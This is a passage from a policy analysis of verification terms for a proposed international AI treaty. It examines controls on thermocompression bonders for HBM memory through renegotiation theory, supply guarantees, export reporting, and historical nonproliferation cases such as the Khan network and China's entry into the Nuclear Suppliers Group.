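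The comparison is also too favorable in one respect. Anyone can measure ozone, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell, whereas the evidence on bonders would be partly secret and each change would mainly affect one country.

### When states should plan to renegotiate

The Montreal Protocol's parties adjust a treaty that has no end date. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, asks when states should instead limit an agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate it. In her model, two states learn how an agreement divides the gains between them only after it takes effect. Both are risk-averse, so they hesitate to commit permanently to terms that might turn out badly. A first agreement of limited length lets them learn how the gains are divided, correct the division and then commit permanently.

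Planned renegotiation becomes more valuable as the division of gains becomes more uncertain, but less valuable when other events make it hard to tell what the agreement itself has done. Renegotiation also has drawbacks, so states that expect to learn little should settle the terms once.

Koremenos's main case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. America's European allies, who worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies, demanded the 25-year term, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book about the treaty's extension. By 1995 these fears had faded enough for the parties to extend the treaty indefinitely. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she later tested a related theory on a random sample of agreements and found that states use limited durations more when uncertainty is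 greater.

The theory seems to favour a short first term for the supplier layer because replication time is very uncertain, but the evidence that arrives during the term is also noisy. In the earlier example, when inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of spotting a copy, five years without a detection barely changed the estimate. Parties who met after those five years would gain almost nothing from renegotiating. Good plant inspections would make renegotiation more valuable, which is another reason to start them early.

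A more serious difficulty is that renegotiation in the model from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011) reflects what the parties have learned but not changes in their bargaining power, according to notes on the paper on the blog Monotonous Menagerie. For bonders these are nearly the same thing, because the parties learn whether China can do without Hanmi. If it can, the supplier states would be asking for permanent plant inspections when they had least to offer.

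The supplier states should therefore agree, before the layer starts, on the terms that will apply after it ends. One workable combination is a fixed latest date for relying on supplier reports, triggers that can move that date earlier, and more frequent plant inspections that begin automatically when the date arrives or a trigger is met. The states could leave for renegotiation only the details that depend on effects nobody can predict, such as how much inspections disrupt production.

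### Terms that could lengthen replication time

A treaty can also try to make the layer last longer by guaranteeing supply. If cutting off supply encourages copying, as it probably would for bonders, a guarantee should discourage it.

Suppose a guarantee adds a year to the replication time. If set-up takes two years and replication would otherwise take three to seven, the layer's average useful life rises from three years to four. If there is a 40% chance that China already has an adequate bonder, the average rises only from 1.8 years to 2.4, because a guarantee can't delay replication that has already happened.

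The Iran deal contained a guarantee of this kind. Iran was to buy fuel for its Tehran research reactor commercially, and if no company would sell, the other governments had to supply the enriched uranium themselves. They would deliver it in batches of about 5 kg, each only after inspectors had verified the use of the previous one. A memory maker could receive bonders the same way, with each delivery depending on a complete inventory of the previous one.

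China would have to believe the promise. In the Iran deal, the US administration undertook not to reimpose sanctions, "acting consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", but a later president reimposed them. A Congress that is considering the MATCH Act could break a promise about bonders just as easily. Spare bonders stored in a neutral country would be more convincing than a promise. Annex I mentions an IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan that holds uranium for states that can't buy it elsewhere. The treaty body could likewise release the bonders under fixed rules if a supplier state stopped sales for reasons unrelated to compliance. Twenty of them would cost about $25 million at SemiAnalysis's price, which is little for a treaty of this importance.

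Suppliers could also **seal or lease** the machines. European companies supply uranium centrifuges to plants in France and the US as black boxes, so the customer operates the plant but never sees inside the machines. A sealed bonder would give Chinese engineers less to copy, and a lease would require the state to return the machine long before it wore out. If the state refused to return leased machines, inspectors would at least know how many it had.

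Bonders are harder to seal than centrifuges. A centrifuge spins for years inside a closed casing, but operators have to adjust a bonder when the memory changes, and probably clean and realign it too. The supplier's staff could do this work, which would also restore some of the observation that toolmakers have lost in China. But the bonders already in China aren't sealed, so Chinese engineers can keep studying them. Sealing machines also doesn't stop domestic development. China bought Russian centrifuge plants in the 1990s and was operating centrifuges of its own design commercially by the early 2010s. That delay is longer than three to seven years, though nobody can say how much of it was due to the Russian supply.

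**Limits on domestic toolmaking** would go further. Iran agreed to make centrifuges only as its enrichment plan required. For most of the first ten years, it could replace broken centrifuges only with stored ones, and resume making the oldest type only if the number in storage fell to 500. From the end of year eight, it could build up to 200 a year of each of two advanced types, but without rotors until year ten. It could model new designs on computers but needed the joint commission's approval to build a prototype.

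A limit of 200 bonders a year would be useless, since a dozen can be enough for a large violation. The rule about rotors is a much more promising model. A Chinese toolmaker could build machines that are complete except for the bond heads, and inspectors could keep the heads under seal until a declared plant needed them. Even this would be difficult to negotiate, because the limits would affect an industry that has nothing to do with AI. Enrichment centrifuges have few other uses, but Chinese packaging companies use thermocompression bonders for ordinary chips.

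**Declaring domestic toolmakers** doesn't lengthen the replication time, but none of the other limits can work without it. Iran had to give inspectors an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, which they could number and count. It also had to declare the machines that made these parts, and inspectors could monitor them continuously. Monitoring therefore covered the production of centrifuge parts as well as the centrifuges. For bonders, the equivalent would be monitoring the equipment that makes the heated heads and positioning stages.

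Iran accepted all this in stages. Under the interim agreement of 2013, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, inspectors got managed access to the workshops that made rotors and assembled centrifuges, and Iran received some sanctions relief. China might similarly open its bonder workshops during the negotiations in return for a first supply guarantee. The other side could then also judge how likely it was that China already had an adequate machine, before anyone decided how much to offer for a supplier layer.

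### Sovereignty, enforcement and withdrawal

China has long aimed to make its own chips, and it could fairly describe these terms as a demand to remain dependent. Reciprocal terms would answer part of that objection. Hanmi, ASMPT and SEMES could declare their factories and count their bond heads under the same rules, and the same inspectors could visit the memory plants of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Caps on Chinese toolmaking would also be easier to accept if they lapsed after five years, and they may not be useful for longer than that anyway. The Iran deal had a similar provision, under which Iran's nuclear program would eventually be treated like that of any other state without nuclear weapons if Iran carried out the deal.

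In an online reply to critics of the draft treaty, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that governments that shared its view of the danger would accept quite invasive verification, and would insist on it if non-invasive checks weren't convincing enough. If that is right, it weakens the case for elaborate supply terms. A government that frightened would presumably also accept permanent inspections of its memory plants, and those inspections don't depend on who makes the bonders. Supply terms are most useful with a government that is only moderately worried and wants something in return.

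Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the obvious penalty, an end to bonder sales, will no longer work once the layer expires. The penalty has to cut off something China still needs, such as lithography machines or general trade. It also has to be fast, because the steps leading to snapback could take 65 days, about twice as long as a quick violation with a thousand accelerators. A treaty could require the accused state to switch off its declared AI chips within days of a serious complaint, while the slower procedure runs. That wouldn't stop a hidden site, but the state would lose the use of its declared chips for as long as it stalled.

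Access to suspicious sites has the same difficulty. Iran and the joint commission could take up to 24 days to settle inspectors' request to visit an undeclared location. Uranium traces can outlast such a delay, but someone could truck away a few bonders and leave no trace. Inspectors looking for a stacking workshop would need access within a day or two.

The commission also shows how a sensible voting rule can stop working when one state leaves. Five of its eight members could decide how Iran should resolve a dispute over access, so the US, the EU and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and China. When the US left, the other four were one vote short. A bonder treaty that depends on one state's vote could fail the same way.

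The hardest objection is that a state can leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A state might accept the bonders a treaty guarantees, learn from them and withdraw once its own machines were ready, when losing foreign supply would hurt it least. Leasing the bonders would let suppliers recover some of them, and a treaty could require their return before a withdrawal takes effect. It could also make access to goods that take longer to copy depend on membership, so that leaving would still hurt a state after the bonder was no longer a chokepoint.

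Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that people who count North Korea as a failure of the treaty overlook how much the treaty's monitoring does to detect violations. With bonders, too, an open withdrawal would at least give warning, whereas a secret copy would not. But the warning is useful only if other governments have time to act on it, and the timelines for bonders are much shorter than the three years North Korea took.

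The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) is more pessimistic about the incentives. It argues from the cases of Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran that the nuclear regime rewards states that build weapons and endangers those that comply. A government that draws the same conclusion about AI will treat any agreed delay as time to prepare. Better drafting can't remove that motive, but it can make staying in the treaty more attractive if the supply guarantee continues after China has copied the bonder. The supplier states would still need inspections at that point, and in return they would be offering China good foreign machines that it no longer strictly needed.

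## Whether the copying state's equipment exports spread the problem

A state that copies the bonder removes its own production from the foreign toolmakers' records. If it then exports bonders, it can remove other states' production too. A packaging company in a third country could order from a Chinese toolmaker, and Hanmi would not count the machine or send engineers to service it. The supplier layer would then have gaps even in states that could not build a bonder themselves.

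How long the layer lasts in such a state depends on the exporter as well as on the state's own engineers. Suppose state A copies the tool after T_A years and makes its first unreported sale to state B x years later, while B would need T_B years to copy the tool alone. The layer fails in B after

min(T_B, T_A + x).

Say B would need twelve years to copy the equipment and A needs five. If A makes its first unreported sale two years after that, the layer in B lasts seven years. If A reports every sale, it lasts twelve. The delay x before the first unreported sale could be long, because a foreign buyer needs a bonder that runs with only occasional help, while a secret plant in A can keep the machine's designers nearby to fix it.

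### Machines, parts and know-how

| Export | What the buyer gains | What inspectors could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Finished bonders | Stacking capacity once the machine is installed and adjusted | Orders, shipments, installation and servicing |
| Specialised parts, such as bond heads | Repairs to machines it already has, or a shorter path to its own bonder | Orders and shipments of those parts |
| Know-how: drawings, software, experienced engineers | The ability to build and improve bonders without further imports | Engineers' travel and employment, but rarely a copied file |

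Finished machines are the easiest of these exports to track and the quickest to use. Know-how takes longer to use, but once exported, it cannot be recalled under a later rule.

The effect also depends on whether the buyer belongs to the treaty. A reported sale to a member state does little damage, because inspectors can visit the machine there. If the buyer is outside the treaty, inspectors learn only where the machine first went, since nobody can check that it stays there.

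Resale is a problem even if the exporter is honest. Suppose 20 exported bonders each have a 1% chance a year of being resold without notice. After five years, the chance that at least one has been resold this way is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Older machines may be the most likely to be resold, since memory makers will want to replace them as stacks get taller. A violator can still use them to make eight-die stacks. This applies equally to Hanmi's old machines and Chinese ones.

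### What Chinese toolmakers sell abroad

Chinese toolmakers seem to have exported almost nothing in 2023. According to CSIS, they supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of what customers in China bought. If China bought a third of the world's equipment that year, its purchases from domestic companies came to 0.096 / 3 = 3.2% of world sales, which equals those companies' total sales. If it bought only 30%, about a tenth of their sales went abroad.

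The same subtraction doesn't work for 2025. China bought $49.3 billion of the $135.1 billion of equipment sold worldwide, or 36.5%, according to figures from the industry association SEMI in Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026). If domestic companies had 35% of that market, as Shivakumar and colleagues report, their home sales alone would be 12.8% of world sales. But Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, put China's share of world sales at 12.6% in its strongest category, wafer-polishing machines, and lower in all the others. The two sets of figures must count different things, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give China's exports.

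There is better evidence that Chinese companies want to export. Shu's *Chinese semiconductor suppliers expand SEA presence at SEMICON SEA 2026* (2026) reports from a trade fair in Kuala Lumpur that Chinese toolmakers in Southeast Asia are expanding from packaging and testing into earlier production steps and setting up subsidiaries in Singapore. AMEC, which makes etching equipment, aims to be among the world's leading equipment suppliers by 2035. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) says that more than 220 production lines worldwide use AMEC's machines, but not how many are outside China. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly tested AMEC's etchers only for their factories in China, so purchases after those trials wouldn't be exports.

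None of these accounts gives the value of China's equipment exports or their share of toolmakers' revenue, and none documents the export of a Chinese bonder. The lack of a documented export is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a sale of one or two machines would probably go unreported. PrecisioNext has advertised its Loong bonders in an English-language trade publication, so it presumably wants foreign customers. But Dohmen and Feldgoise find that China lost world market share in 2025 in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools, the group that includes bonders. There was therefore no sign that year of a surge in Chinese sales.

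Competition at home gives Chinese toolmakers a reason to sell abroad. An industry official says in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) that dozens of Chinese companies make similar tools for the same steps. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese toolmakers had record revenues in 2025 but lower margins. They can also compete on price. An analyst at TechInsights told Reuters, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that Chinese tools can cost 20–30% less than comparable foreign ones.

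But a shortage of parts may delay exports. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the toolmakers' order books are full into 2027 and that slow component deliveries could delay their revenue. A company that can't get enough parts for its domestic customers has little to spare for foreign ones. Reuters adds that Chinese toolmakers have smaller service networks than their rivals and face long qualification trials, worries about intellectual property and possible pressure from Washington.

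Customs records would track this trade poorly. The three largest US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, much more than customs data on the origin of shipments suggest, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. An analyst quoted there explains that American toolmakers have been expanding their factories in Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies with Singapore subsidiaries could create the same gap. A bonder assembled in Singapore and sold to Malaysia would not appear in China's export statistics, so a treaty should require toolmakers to report every machine, wherever it ships from.

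### What a buyer could do with the machines

A state that buys ten bonders also needs memory dies and base dies to make HBM, and processors to make accelerators. Few states have memory plants, and China couldn't easily sell one to the others. Its toolmakers have only 0.2% of the world lithography market, according to Dohmen and Feldgoise, and CXMT makes its own dies largely with foreign machines. Bonder exports are therefore likely to create hidden packaging sites years before they create new HBM producers.

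A hidden packaging site could still be enough for a violation. The thousand Ascend 950DTs in the earlier example needed 160,000 memory dies, or about 320 wafers. At roughly 130 grams each, the wafers would weigh about 40 kilograms. They would fit in 13 standard carriers, which someone could drive across a border in a van. The state exporting the equipment might also supply the dies. If China wanted to break the treaty without risking an inspection at home, it could sell bonders to a friendly state outside the treaty, then send the dies and processors, and run the finished accelerators there.

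An exported bonder is useless without dies to stack, and it would have none if inspectors accounted for every die at the declared memory plants. Tracking dies is therefore the best protection against both exported bonders and secret domestic ones, though so few wafers would need to go missing that the loss would be hard to notice.

Trade between two copying states would be worse, because each could supply what the other lacked. Suppose state A needs three years to copy bonders and nine to copy memory dies, while state B needs ten years for bonders and four for memory dies. Working alone, A would have both after nine years and B after ten, but if they trade, each could have both after four. Treaty drafters who estimated each state separately would expect denial to last more than twice as long as it would. For now, the risk is mostly theoretical, because nearly all the memory plants outside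 China belong to companies from the US and its allies.

Exports also give inspectors more to watch. A domestic sale can stay within one city, whereas an exported machine needs a foreign buyer, a shipper, a cross-border payment and usually a visit from the toolmaker's engineers. Foreign governments can see some of this, and it would help them judge the exporter's progress. If a packaging company in Malaysia bought a Chinese thermocompression bonder and used it successfully, analysts would have much better evidence than they do now that China had an adequate machine.

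### The Khan network and North Korean missiles

Suppliers outside export-control agreements have undermined controls before. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) describe how developing countries traded nuclear and missile technology among themselves. They call this second-tier proliferation because the sellers were outside the groups of established suppliers that had agreed on export rules. They warn that these networks, if nobody stopped them, would eventually make export controls irrelevant, since members could get whatever they lacked from one another.

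In 1975 A. Q. Khan brought designs and a list of component suppliers home to Pakistan from his job at a Dutch enrichment plant. He went on to lead Pakistan's centrifuge program, and his network later offered Libya a nearly complete centrifuge plant and earned an estimated $100 million there. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge components, which went through Dubai to hide their destination. A Turkish company bought motors and frequency converters for the network.

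In October 2003 the authorities stopped the ship BBC China in an Italian port and found components for several thousand centrifuges. They missed the Turkish parts, which were found only when the same ship docked in Tripoli the following March.

The network also sold used equipment. A businessman who worked with Khan admitted selling Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million. By 1995, Iran could reportedly assemble 500 working centrifuges from this equipment, other purchases and parts made at home. A treaty that tracked only new bonders could miss a similar sale of used ones.

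In the late 1970s North Korea bought several Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt, reverse-engineered them, and developed its own versions. It then sold missiles to Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen. Because neither North Korea nor its customers belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the suppliers' agreement on missile exports, the sales broke no agreement. Pakistan apparently provided centrifuge technology in exchange for missiles. Braun and Chyba think that such help can shorten a program considerably, and that North Korea was on course to halve the usual time for developing centrifuges.

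In 1989 Pakistan agreed to buy 34 short-range missiles from China. By the early 1990s the US was pressing China to observe the missile-export rules, and Pakistan evidently turned to North Korea, whose missile could fly three to four times as far. Getting China to accept the rules had sent its customer to a supplier that hadn't accepted them. Admitting China to a supplier layer for bonders would work better as long as no third seller existed.

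### Where the comparison breaks down

A state that buys bonders still depends on dies from a handful of plants. Centrifuge buyers are less dependent, because many countries have uranium, and a state with enough centrifuges and a way of converting uranium to gas can make bomb material. Missiles are even less like bonders, because buyers can use them as delivered.

Bonders are harder to intercept than centrifuge parts, though. Khan's customers needed 1,000 to 1,500 of his simpler centrifuges to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium a year, by Braun and Chyba's figures, so they had to order parts by the thousand. North Korea's search for parts for about 4,000 centrifuges ended when a shipment of aluminium tubes from Germany was stopped in Egypt, even though the freight papers named a Chinese aircraft maker as the buyer. A violator might need only two or three bonders, and one crate attracts less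 attention than tonnes of tubing. Thermocompression bonders also have ordinary uses in chip packaging, so a buyer wouldn't need such an elaborate cover story.

China also has more to lose from reckless exports than North Korea, which had little foreign trade. It sells to almost every country, and its toolmakers want foreign customers to trust them. This makes reckless exports less likely, but a government may still arm an ally for strategic reasons, as China did with Pakistan. Braun and Chyba describe China as the main historical supporter of Pakistan's nuclear program, which reportedly received a warhead design, a reactor and 5,000 magnets for centrifuges.

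The historical record is also uncertain. Braun and Chyba rely heavily on press reports that quote unnamed officials, and they can't settle whether Khan acted for his government or partly for himself. If governments ran the trade, a treaty needs to change their incentives, but if Khan acted largely alone, a government could sign in good faith and still fail to control its own toolmakers.

### China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group

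In May 2004, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members follow common rules for nuclear exports. By then it had been able to make nuclear equipment for decades and had helped Pakistan's program, so the case shows that a state can accept export limits after it no longer needs foreign suppliers. Under a supplier layer, China would be asked to accept similar limits once its bonders were good enough to export.

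Disputes continued after China joined the group. China later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, even though the group's rules require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection and Pakistan doesn't. China argued that an agreement from before 2004 covered the reactors, and the US disagreed. A bonder treaty should therefore require a new supplier to list its existing contracts when it joins, with quantities and delivery dates, so that it can't later claim an old contract covers a new sale.

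The NSG is also a weak model for verification. Its rules are voluntary, and it has no inspectors to check what members ship. Braun and Chyba also worry that admitting more members could weaken the rules, because the group decides by consensus and its rules can be only as strict as the least willing member will accept. But leaving suppliers out can also weaken control over exports, as it did with Malaysia, which was not a member when Scomi made the centrifuge parts there.

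They endorse several recommendations from a US government audit. Members should share their export decisions, including refusals, more fully and quickly. Some had never reported refusing a licence, so a buyer turned down in one country could try another without anyone noticing. Members should also adopt changes to the control lists faster, since some took up to a year. New members should have working export controls before they join.

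Sharing refusals would be particularly useful for bonders. If Hanmi turned down an unknown packaging company because the company wouldn't say where the machine was going, Naura and ASMPT should hear about it before the company contacts them.

### The rules in Article VI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with equipment sales in its Article VI. No party may sell or transfer AI chips or the machines that make them unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the transaction. The rules then depend on the goods and the buyer:

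| Goods | Transfer within or between parties | Transfer to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Machines that make AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council, which weighs the risk that the buyer diverts the machine or leaves the treaty | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the machines that make them | No restriction under Article VI | Needs authorisation and tracking |

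A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban, because the body could still approve an exception. Under the stricter reading in the draft's commentary, parties may sell to each other but not to outsiders. Negotiators would have to choose between the two. A ban is easier to enforce, because any Chinese bonder found outside the treaty area would prove that someone had violated it.

The draft is stricter about machines than about chips because machines last longer. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry with imported equipment and then withdraws. They count the right to make and own AI chips as a reward for joining. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet unless the parties forbade that too, and renting might reduce the demand for smuggled bonders. Braun and Chyba similarly argue that as second-tier trade in nuclear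 technology grows, controls on established suppliers matter less and inducements for buyers to comply matter more.

The consensus rule covers sales within a state as well as between states, and the Executive Council starts with only the US and China as members. If bonders count as equipment for AI chips, the US could block a sale from Naura to CXMT, and China could block one from Hanmi to SK Hynix. This might suit a treaty meant to limit HBM production everywhere. It would also give China a say over its competitors' expansion, which could make the limits on its own toolmakers easier to accept. But South Korea would have no vote on its own companies' sales unless the Council admitted it, and the supplier layer depends most on Korean cooperation.

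Three gaps would need closing before Article VI could control bonders:

- **Ordinary packaging.** A toolmaker could sell a thermocompression bonder for phone chips, and Article VI doesn't restrict transfers of non-AI equipment between parties. The buyer could then use it to stack memory. The draft leaves many of its definitions to an annex, which should classify bonders by what they can do rather than by what the buyer says it will make.
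- **Machines that nobody sells.** A chip company with its own toolmaker, like Huawei with SiCarrier, could build bonders for its own use. Whether moving one between workshops counts as a transfer is unclear. Article VI does provide for monitoring of key inputs to chip production, and this would have to cover such workshops.
- **Dies and know-how.** The rules on transfers mention AI chips and equipment but not loose memory dies, although monitoring of chip production starts with the fabrication of HBM. Another article forbids parties to teach or share prohibited research, which can include advances in making chips for AI. Drawings of an existing bonder might not count, because copying an old machine isn't an advance.

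### Reporting exports

The draft already contains a procedure for moving AI chips that would suit bonders. A party gives at least 14 days' notice and waits for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body. If the exporter declares twelve bonders and the importer declares ten, inspectors know at once that two are missing.

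Reports from both the exporting and importing governments help only if the two don't collude. If both want a secret site, they will leave the machine out of their reports. Inspectors would then need evidence from someone else, such as a shipping company, a supplier of bond heads or an engineer who installed the machine.

The reports should continue after delivery. Each report could give the machine's serial number and site, and the toolmaker would add later service visits, large parts orders and any resale. Inspectors could then compare the number of bonders a buyer has with its purchases of memory dies. They should visit a packaging company that has ten bonders but buys only enough dies to keep one busy, although it may simply have planned badly.

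If China joined on these terms and copied the bonder, the supplier layer would stop working only inside China, where plant inspections would have to take over. The layer could keep working in other states until another country copied the bonder and sold it without reporting. This could take much longer than three to seven years, because few other countries have China's industry or its reasons to try. But inspectors would also have to be able to check Chinese toolmakers' reports, and a secret toolmaker could export as easily as supply a plant at home.

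### Whether the exporter would comply

A government that fears superintelligence has good reason to keep bonders away from outsiders, regardless of who made them. China would gain nothing from a treaty that restrained the US but let a third state build a secret project with Chinese machines. Refusing to join the reporting system would also make every legal Chinese export suspect and give importing states a reason to buy from Hanmi instead. These incentives are weaker if China wants to help an ally violate the treaty, or to use the ally's territory for its own violation. It would then export the machines in secret, and its membership in the reporting system would mainly give others false reassurance.

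For a large company, illegal sales would hardly be worth the risk. Twelve bonders at 25% below SemiAnalysis's price would bring in about $11 million. Deutsche Bank expects Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research each to have more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, according to the same Reuters report, so the sale would add about 1% at most. Even if it were all profit and the chance of discovery were only 10%, a penalty of more than $110 million should deter the sale, and losing access to foreign markets could easily cost the company more than that.

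A small toolmaker close to bankruptcy is more dangerous because it has little to lose. China has dozens of toolmakers, and insiders expect the market to consolidate. Fewer companies would eventually be easier to monitor, but those that fail will leave behind unsold machines, drawings and unemployed engineers. Khan's network relied on such engineers, including Europeans who had worked for suppliers to the enrichment industry and later set up as consultants. A treaty could require the government to register a failed toolmaker's bonders and bond heads within days and to buy any that found no approved buyer. At about $1 million a machine, this would be one of the treaty's cheaper obligations. The engineers would be harder to track, and offering them decent jobs at declared toolmakers would probably work better than a travel ban.
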